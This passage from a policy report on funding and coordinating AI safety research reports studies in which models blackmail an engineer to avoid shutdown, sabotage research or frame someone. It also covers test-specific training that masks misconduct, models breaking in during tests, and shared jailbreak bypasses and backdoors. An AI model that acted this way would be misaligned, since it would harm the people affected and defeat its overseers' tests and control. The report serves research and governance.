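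A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a model is using partway through its computation. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The original lens averages such tables over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) sort the internal activity into clusters, calculate a separate table for each and largely discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they describe the work as preliminary. They published the code, so a university team could try it on an open-weight model.

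A programme that funds tools for interpreting a model's internals needs test cases with known answers. For example, one team could train a model to behave differently under a secret condition, and another could try to find that condition from the internals alone. Without such a check, a plausible interpretation of the internals may be no more reliable than the model's own account.

### Does training for good conduct carry over?

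Developers would depend less on catching misconduct if training made models behave well in untested situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an agent can blackmail an engineer to prevent its shutdown. The researchers concluded that Claude 4 models had failed such tests mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chats, with no examples of agents using tools.

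Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasons in its answers | about 30 | about 3% |
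| A larger set with ethical reasons | 85 | about 1% |
| The model advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Examples of correct behaviour helped only a little until they included reasons. The advice data contained about 1/28 as much text as the largest dataset but worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in these examples and the model only gave advice. The quality of the answers also mattered. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why.

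The advice data also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit of its conduct, while training on imitations of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such imitations, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Training on a test can therefore destroy its value as a warning without fixing the underlying problem.

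Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in another the benefits of the documents lasted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that such documents can change what a model learns afterwards. Two models given identical training in good conduct could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. A funder therefore can't judge a set of training examples without knowing what the model was trained on before them.

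These results have limitations. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose main training ended before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it, but they might still have noticed that the story was artificial. The experiments mostly involved Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

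Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. The company says it has used these techniques in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins during tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for a narrow task. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that some methods generalise much better than others, but not that any of them generalises to everything.

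Automation could make the weakness harder to notice. The German article *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic system that searches the literature, proposes a training method, tries it and keeps what works. The system improved scores for all ten kinds of misbehaviour studied without reducing the models' general ability, but this did not show that the improvements extended beyond the ten benchmarks. A system that keeps whatever raises a score may find methods that fit the test too closely, as the imitation dilemmas did.

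An outside team could check for this by writing new test situations after training ends and keeping them from the developer until the model has been scored. The situations should include long tasks that use tools, since safety training based on chats did not carry over to agents. Repeating the work on models from several companies would also show whether teaching reasons works in general or depends on how Anthropic trains Claude.

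## Deciding what rivals can share

To repeat an experiment on several companies' models, a team needs material from each company. Some of the material it may need is safe to share with anyone, but some would help an attacker or help a competitor build a more capable model. The Singapore Consensus counts shared data filters as an area of mutual interest, but each programme still has to work out what else rivals can safely share.

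### Safety research as a public good

The usual argument for giving safety research away is that it is a public good. In economics, a public good is something that people can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using, such as a stable climate. A satellite network is a "club good" because its owner can shut people out. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies tend to spend too little on a public good because each pays the full cost of its safety work, while much of the benefit goes to others.

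Suppose a new test would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million in losses. Together they would save $20 million, but a company that paid alone would lose $6 million, so each waits for another to pay. If they split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. Each would still prefer to let the other four pay, so such arrangements need a way to make members pay their share. A company that stood to save $12 million would pay for the test alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a powerful state may likewise benefit enough from some safety research to provide it whatever others do.

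The argument is strongest for the outcome of the research. Nobody can be excluded from the benefits of fewer AI-assisted attacks, but a company can keep secret the classifier that prevents them. Blomquist and colleagues also describe "safety-capability entanglement", in which a safety measure makes models more capable or needs a capable model to work. Training on human feedback, for example, makes models more useful as well as safer.

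A company has less reason to share a safety method that would also improve a rival's product. If the rival adopts the method, the company might avoid $3 million in harm from the rival's models but lose $5 million in sales. Sharing would leave the company $2 million worse off, so it will keep the method to itself even if the public would gain far more than that. For a government, the loss might be a military advantage, and sharing could then be the wrong choice for the public too, even if the research is considered a public good.

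### Four risks of working with a rival

Rivals have shared sensitive technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this case among others to show why rivals cooperate. They then identify four ways in which cooperation on AI safety could go wrong:

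- Joint research could make frontier models more capable everywhere, as a side effect.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A discovery that helped every developer equally would advance capabilities without changing who leads, so a government might accept it but refuse one that mainly helped its rival. Bucknall and colleagues rated all four risks for four areas of research.

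| Area | More capable models everywhere | Rival catches up | Secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

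A protocol is a written procedure, such as a rule for what to report after an incident. Its drafters mostly write down what all parties already know, so nobody has to reveal anything new. They can also specify an outcome and let each side choose its own method. Politics is a greater danger than espionage here, because governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own industries.

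Verification mechanisms check an existing claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The parties can agree in advance what the check will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors whose resolution they had agreed beforehand. Some information could still leak, since an inspector in a data centre may notice its security systems. A partner who helps write the checking software could also build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing such software in the open and paying people to find its flaws.

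Evaluations are riskier to share because testers have to get a model to perform at its best, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Asking models to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests of skills related to weapons or hacking also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is riskier still because a partner could use it for almost anything.

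These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they leave out the benefits. Protocols look safe to share partly because they contain little new knowledge, so recipients may also learn the least from them. Methods for verifying how computing power is used are at an early stage, and partners would have to invent much of what they hoped to share. The areas are also broad, so a programme should rate the particular item it wants to share. For example, UK AISI's Inspect, a software framework for running tests, counts as infrastructure but exposes hardly any secrets.

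### A procedure for sorting items

1. Describe the item and name the recipients. "Interpretability" is too broad to judge, but "code for a probe that detects questions about nerve agents" is not.
2. Rate the four risks against what the recipients could already do. A method that they can read about in a published paper adds little risk.
3. Estimate how much safer everyone would be if the recipients used the item. Without this step, the procedure favours items that are harmless but useless.
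4. Divide the item into parts, because the method is often safe to publish when the examples are not.
5. Choose what to do with each part. Publish it if it would be acceptable in the hands of the most dangerous reader. Share it in confidence if it would be acceptable only in the hands of the least trustworthy member of the group. Otherwise, withhold it.
6. Set a date to reconsider, since a secret may lose its value or a recipient may lose the group's trust.

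When members are unsure, they can start by sharing in confidence, because they can widen access later but cannot undo publication. But secrets become harder to keep as the group grows. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of a leak that year is about 18% with ten members and 45% with thirty. Confidentiality also shuts out universities and small companies and prevents outsiders from finding mistakes.

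Rivals who cannot safely work together may still work in parallel. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, as distinct from collaboration, in which the parties work jointly. For example, two institutes could run the same test separately and exchange only the scores.

### Four items sorted

The table applies questions from Bucknall and colleagues to an evaluation protocol, a data filter, a list of bypasses and an interpretability method. They did not rate the last three.

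| Item | Publish | Share in confidence | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter for weapons text | Definitions of categories, error rates | List of terms, trained classifier | Hazardous texts, except from the institute that maintains the filter |
| List of known bypasses | Number and general type, after repair | Working examples, with affected developers | Working examples, from everyone else |
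| Evaluation protocol | Procedure, scoring and reporting rules | Test questions | Techniques for drawing out weapons skills |
| Interpretability method | Method and code, shown on an open-weight model | Findings about a company's own hosted model | Methods that mainly make models more capable |

A competitor that receives the data filter saves the cost of building its own, and its models become less useful to attackers, which benefits everybody. Removing knowledge about weapons does not make a model more capable. Someone could misuse the filter's classifier to find hazardous texts. A government with its own weapons laboratories would learn little this way, so the main worry is a leak to a small group without experts. A supplier could tamper with the filter so that it removed harmless science and weakened a competitor's model, so each developer should have its own staff inspect a sample of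 what the filter removes.

The list of bypasses is more dangerous while the bypasses still work. A bypass that defeats one model may defeat others, so sharing it warns competitors before attackers try it, but also gives them a way to attack the model on which it was first found. The developer of that model should therefore repair it first, then send the example only to companies whose models are affected, with a deadline for repairs. After the deadline, the developer can publish the general type of bypass to help researchers look for similar weaknesses. Bypasses for open-weight models are an exception, because secrecy achieves little when an attacker can retrain the model.

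Rivals that share an evaluation protocol can compare their results. A testing institute can publish how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how graders score its answers. It should keep the questions secret, especially those on dangerous skills, because a government that had a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon could use the test to learn how close it was to building such a model. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. If these environments prove reliable, one country could test another's model without handing over the questions.

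The interpretability method is the hardest to judge because its safety gains can also be commercial gains. A developer that understands why its model fails can correct the failure, whether it was a lie or a mistake in a long calculation. A competitor that copied Anthropic's linear probe, for example, could run better safeguards more cheaply. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safety research can make a system more suitable for release, which a rival might value as much as a higher test score.

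A team can check for this before publishing. It could apply the method to a small open-weight model and measure how much it changes the number of planted faults researchers find and the model's general ability. If detection rose from 40% to 70% and the model's coding score rose by half a point, the team would have a good case for publishing. If the coding score rose by ten points, the team should treat the method as capability research. The result would not be conclusive, because a small model may be a poor guide to a frontier model.

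Withholding an interpretability method may only keep it from rivals for a while. Blomquist and colleagues observe that such findings tend to spread, in a field where researchers usually post their papers and code. Secrecy also harms the science, because other teams cannot check the results the way they checked the maps of models' concepts.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have talked about AI risks on and off since 2023. They held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and six months later agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new round of talks. The first exchange took place that September, during trade negotiations led by the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues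 on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchange as candid and constructive.

At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a session due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026).

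The channel needs the kind of protocol that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest to share. The two sides could agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be to report, and what a warning should contain. A useful warning might cover which systems are at risk, whether the attack is continuing, and what the other side can do about it. It would not have to include a working bypass or the developer's name. Without an agreed threshold, officials may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, or send so many warnings that the other side stops reading them.

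Trump opposed sharing much more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more. The concern about helping a rival catch up is a reasonable argument against sharing computing clusters or techniques that improve a model's performance, but a weak one against agreeing on a common definition of an incident. The case of permissive action links also shows that a leader can gain by making its rival's technology safer.

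The lead may be shorter than Trump said. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were only months behind the frontier. A shorter lead gives Washington more reason to guard its techniques. But it also means Chinese developers will soon have models with the same dangerous abilities, which gives Americans more reason to want good safeguards on those models.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent set out wider aims in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Former US officials had told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that the talks offered insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, a less altruistic reason for holding them. Beijing can presumably learn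 about the United States in the same way, so both delegations have a reason to limit what they share.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included this. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

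The two sides confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue session, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The report predates the session, so it does not establish whether it took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could write these requirements as outcomes, which would let each country keep its methods secret.

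### China's position and its research

The Chinese government presents itself as the more willing partner. It called AI dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China is behind in AI, so it has more to gain from openness and less to lose, and its willingness does not in itself show that it cares more about safety. Trump went further, saying that China wanted to stop American progress.

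The governments also disagree about what cooperation should include. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Such rules would make a shared computing cluster, already among the riskier forms of cooperation, very hard to arrange. Chinese scholars have also contributed to the public-good argument. *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a 2024 working report described by Blomquist and colleagues, counts the ability to govern AI among the goods that countries should share. It also stresses balanced development, and on that view a safety programme is incomplete if it does nothing for poorer countries.

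Chinese institutions do their own safeguards research. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and colleagues at Peking University trained one model to score how helpful an answer was and another to score how harmful it was, then used both scores to train a chatbot. Separating the two scores lets a developer limit harm without simply rewarding refusals. A think tank under China's industry ministry has published voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round. Chinese researchers also helped write the Singapore Consensus.

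Researchers have cooperated more than their governments have. According to Bucknall and colleagues, researchers in China overtook those in Britain in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. A programme can build on these contacts by starting with published methods and open-weight models. Two universities could attack the same open-weight model and compare results without needing secrets from their governments or from companies. They would still have to follow sanctions and export rules, which often require researchers to check who their partners are and whether those partners have military links.

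### What companies share, and what the law allows

American companies have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft founded in 2023. All its members signed an agreement on sharing information in March 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It covers three kinds of information:

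- weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks, as Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* explains;
- threats, such as who might attack and how;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biology or hacking.

The agreement is voluntary. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. A company that shares voluntarily can pass on an early suspicion without proving it, but it can also keep quiet about a failure that would embarrass it. To judge whether the channel works, a funder would need to know how many bypasses members had reported and how quickly other members had made fixes.

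Members have also used the Forum for a more commercial purpose. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI share information there about rivals' attempts at distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. One argument for sharing this information is safety, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies also have a financial reason to stop cheaper competitors, and outsiders may struggle to tell which motive is behind a particular exchange.

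US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A warning about a way to bypass safeguards leaves each company free to decide what to do. An agreement to delay new models is much harder to defend, even if its purpose is safety, because it limits what customers can buy.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in the company's AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked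 the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption would give companies more certainty, but they might use it to protect talks about release dates or prices. Guidance avoids that danger and is easier to revise as the technology changes. But it does not bind the courts, and it would not have stopped customers from filing the September lawsuit. Neither an American exemption nor American guidance would protect a company under European or British competition law, so an international programme would need advice in each jurisdiction.

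A programme can avoid much of the risk by limiting what companies discuss. The Forum's members worked with their lawyers and technical experts to decide what they would share. Meetings could cover weaknesses, threats and test methods, but not prices, customers or release dates. A neutral organisation could collect each company's figures and publish only the totals. Each company should decide on its own whether to delay a model, and should record its reasons.

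## Choosing an organisation and paying for it

A neutral organisation that collects figures from rival companies needs staff, a legal home and funding. Governments can coordinate separate national programmes, pay into a pooled fund that awards grants, or set up a joint laboratory with its own researchers and computers.

| | Coordinated national programmes | Pooled fund | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
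| Control | Each government directs its own staff and money | One administrator runs the selection, and funders can attach conditions | A shared board and director set the agenda |
| Speed | Quick to start, slow to agree on common methods | Months from launch to grants | Years if governments need a treaty, months if one donor pays |
| Cost | Members pay for some of the same work twice | Can start with a few million pounds | $100 million or more with a large computing cluster |
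| Independence | Exposed to each country's politics | Depends on how much any one funder gives | Depends on who supplies the models |
| Computing power | Whatever each country owns or rents | Credits for each project | A cluster that all projects share |

National programmes are the easiest to arrange because no government has to give up control. A government can also show its own institute secret information about weapons, which it is unlikely to give to a foreign grant-maker. But the programmes differ greatly in size and purpose. Canada announced C$50 million over five years when it opened its AI safety institute in November 2024. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. This is contract work for a regulator, not an open call for research. UK AISI is to get an additional £120 million, according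 to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The institutes can coordinate their testing through the Network, but none of them can tell another what to study.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is an example of a pooled fund. The UK government launched it on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. AISI's announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, reports that new backers had added £12 million by February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million. The backers include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, four companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services), and philanthropic and private investors such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The announcement gives an individual amount only for OpenAI, which contributed £5.6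 million.

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that two of the backers, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, offered computing resources. Government Transformation's *UK leads global push on safe AI with £15m Alignment Project* puts the cloud credits at up to £5 million. Venture capital investors could also buy shares in companies with a safety product.

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest, which UK AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 101 reached the next stage. Each shortlisted team then worked for about a month with a "research sponsor" from the institute, who helped improve its plan and budget. The sponsors took no part in the final assessment. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project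 Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that they might have acted as advocates for proposals they had helped to write. Other experts reviewed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won grants.

Using two stages saved applicants a lot of work. If the short form took three working days and a full proposal another 15, applicants spent about 3,900 days on 800 short forms and 101 full proposals, or 18 years of one person's time. If all 800 had written full proposals, they would have spent 14,400 days, or 65 years.

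The institute planned to tell applicants the outcome by 19 November, 16 weeks after the launch. The government announced the awards in February, which is still fast for a fund with so many backers.

### What the grants paid for

The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the fund recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months. It covered all eligible costs but normally paid monthly in arrears, after a team had reported on its milestones. A university can wait for the money, but a new non-profit may struggle to pay salaries in the meantime. The fund also didn't pay for equipment meant mainly for use after the project. Grants on these terms can support many researchers without providing a computing cluster or realistic test environment that later teams could use.

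Grant-holders own what they invent, but the fund receives a free licence that it can pass on to others. This could help adoption, since a developer might get a working method without negotiating with a university. Limits on publication depend on who provides the money. Investors in a start-up may want it to withhold a method that a university team would have published.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing Scientist AI, one of three projects the institute describes. The system tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own, which should make it less likely to deceive.

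The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also want to know what a designer can achieve by making a system forget things, which employers cannot do with human employees.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. The Stanford method should reach solutions with known probabilities. If that holds for larger models, developers might be able to steer training away from simple solutions that are misaligned.

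These projects need very different amounts of computing power. Economic theory needs hardly any, but the Stanford team has to test its optimiser on models large enough for the result to matter.

### What £27 million buys

The 60 grants totalled £27 million, a mean of £450,000. It is unclear from the announcements whether the total includes the £5 million in cloud credits. If it does, the mean in cash was about £367,000. For comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over $5 million for 11 projects, a mean of about $455,000 (£340,000).

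With more than 800 applications, the success rate was at most 7.5%. UK AISI's earlier Systemic Safety Grants were just as hard to win, with 20 awards from over 300 applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The shortlist is a better guide than the success rate to whether good research went unfunded, because many applications may have been weak. It contained 41 unsuccessful proposals that had passed the first review and received a month of expert help. Funding them all at the mean grant would have cost another £18.5 million.

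DIGIT, a technology news site, called £27 million a rounding error beside the trillions going into AI development. The fund is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Over a 13-week quarter, that is about $884,000 a minute, so Nvidia takes in the equivalent of the whole fund in about 40 minutes.

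If a researcher costs £120,000 a year, £27 million pays for 225 years of work. At the rent of $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier, it would pay for 10,000 high-end chips for only 50 days. The fund can therefore support a good deal of theory and many small experiments, but it could not pay for one frontier model.

Private donors now make single grants as large as the whole fund. Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the Hugging Face breach, runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

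### The second round

In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that a second round of the AI Security Institute's fund, *The Alignment Project*, would open that summer. The fund's website now states that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The notice gives no reason. The institute expects to run further academic grant programmes but has not named a successor.

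Its other grants do not fill the gap. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, but the fund's call opened in March 2025, before the Alignment Project existed. The extra £120 million announced in October 2026 is for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, and the Treasury did not mention grants to outside researchers.

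The same announcement included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. This work is useful for resilience, but it does not replace research on misalignment. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, saw the lab as part of a strategy to create institutions outside existing government departments. Such institutions can keep a team together for years, whereas a grant-holder who has hired someone for 12 months needs to know whether there will be another funding call.

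A fund can protect itself by reserving money for a second round before it announces the first. If the Alignment Project had held back a third of its £27 million, it could have made 40 average-sized grants in the first round and 20 in the second. Twenty good projects would have had to wait, and some teams might have given up. But the fund could have used the later money to extend projects that were working, and applicants would have known that they could apply again.

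### What company money does to independence

OpenAI supplied about 21% of the fund, enough for 12 average grants. Grant-holders may find faults in models that OpenAI or another corporate backer sells, so outsiders need some assurance that the companies cannot suppress such work.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection and only increases the number of approved projects that the fund can afford. This arrangement is sensible because a company has little chance to influence a choice that reviewers made before its money arrived. However, the fund's rules are looser. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* says that each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and that funders other than the British government may set different terms. A company could use these rights to avoid paying for a study of its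 own models.

Funding can also affect research without any interference from the funder. An applicant who hopes for another grant may avoid topics that could embarrass a funder. A team that relies on one company's credits will probably study that company's models, and it may hesitate to publish findings that could end its access.

OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore theory and unusual ideas. The fund's grants for economics and optimisers fit the role OpenAI describes for outsiders well. But a programme that fully accepted this division would leave companies to examine their own frontier models, where outside checks are most needed.

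One remedy is to limit the share of the fund that any company may provide. The other backers gave about £21.4 million. Under a cap of 10% of the total, OpenAI could have given only £2.4 million, and the fund would have lost £3.2 million, or about seven average grants. A fund might prefer to accept the full amount but require companies to pay into a common account after it has selected the projects, and give them no right to score applications and no say over publication. It should also publish how much each backer gave, in cash and in credits.

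Conflicts of interest also arise among researchers, since few people know the subject well. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero received a grant. This is not necessarily improper, because the advisers guide the fund's general direction and other experts reviewed the proposals. Under the rules, the institute considers conflicts from the first stage onwards. Publishing who withdrew from which decisions would let outsiders see how well this worked.

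Philanthropic money can depend on AI companies too. Coefficient Giving's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, held a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $500 million. They moved it into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. Any large gain will therefore go to philanthropy rather than to them, but the money available for grants still rises and falls with Anthropic's value. Stan reports that the next wave of funding, about $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. A safety organisation that relies on such funding could lose income when AI companies do badly, even if their models remain dangerous.

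Governments have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the British Biosecurity Lab support worth up to £200 million, twice the government's own contribution. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) specifies that this support consists of credits, access to models and technical help, and includes no cash grants. Credits may cost a company much less than their listed price, and the laboratory can spend them only with the company that issued them. A programme should therefore value credits at what it would otherwise pay for the same work, and keep enough cash to switch suppliers.

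### Proposals for a joint laboratory

The best-known models for a joint laboratory are CERN, the European centre for particle physics near Geneva, and ITER, the international fusion project in France. Physicists share these institutions because no university could afford the equipment. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, proposed a similar AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

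The proposed laboratory would have engineers, a large amount of computing power and agreements with leading developers for access to models. It would bring leading researchers, including some who had never worked on safety, together in one place so they could share results quickly. Governments, companies and civil society groups could take part, and membership could start small and widen later. The laboratory would publish its findings on safety. Its members could jointly own any discoveries with commercial value, or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

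Ho and colleagues also set out the main objections. The first is that the laboratory might take safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models, where they can see how a model develops and argue for changes before its release. These moves would add no one to the field, and the companies would have fewer people able to judge the laboratory's advice. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which let researchers work at the laboratory without leaving their companies. Researchers paid by both would have divided loyalties, though, so the laboratory should not let them decide what it publishes about their companies.

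Companies may also refuse to provide their models because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, learn how the company trained the model, or use the model's answers to train an imitation. Any of these could erode the developer's lead and spread dangerous capabilities to people with weaker safeguards. Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing up sensitive information and giving each project only the access it needs. Red-teamers can often work through an API. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but Ho and colleagues suggest they may not need the newest model.

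That last suggestion is less reassuring now than in 2023, because a laboratory that had only older models could develop general methods but might miss behaviour that is more common in newer ones, such as recognising when they are being tested. Ho and colleagues left open whether their Safety Project would be the best way to do this research, partly because of the problem of access.

### Calls for a "CERN for AI"

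People who call for a "CERN for AI" may mean quite different institutions. Some want a laboratory that makes other developers' models safer, as do Ho and colleagues, who cite an earlier article by Samuel Hammond calling for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety. Others want governments to build frontier models together.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops a plan of the second kind, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models in partnership with companies. They would start with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and eventually take over the remaining frontier projects. Training would take place at sites with tight security. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Members would join partly to get access to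 scarce AI chips.

A laboratory that built its own frontier model would not have to ask a company for access, but it would cost vastly more. Belfield estimated that the largest training runs possible by 2030 would need cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $100 billion is nearly 2,800 times the Alignment Project's funding. The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge computing clusters, and Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if developers found a cheaper route.

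Such a laboratory would also make AI more capable, which is a serious drawback for a safeguards programme. The partnership might slow the race between companies if it replaced the other frontier projects, but otherwise it would be another competitor. A government that wanted only safety research could avoid this risk by paying companies for secure access, which would cost far less.

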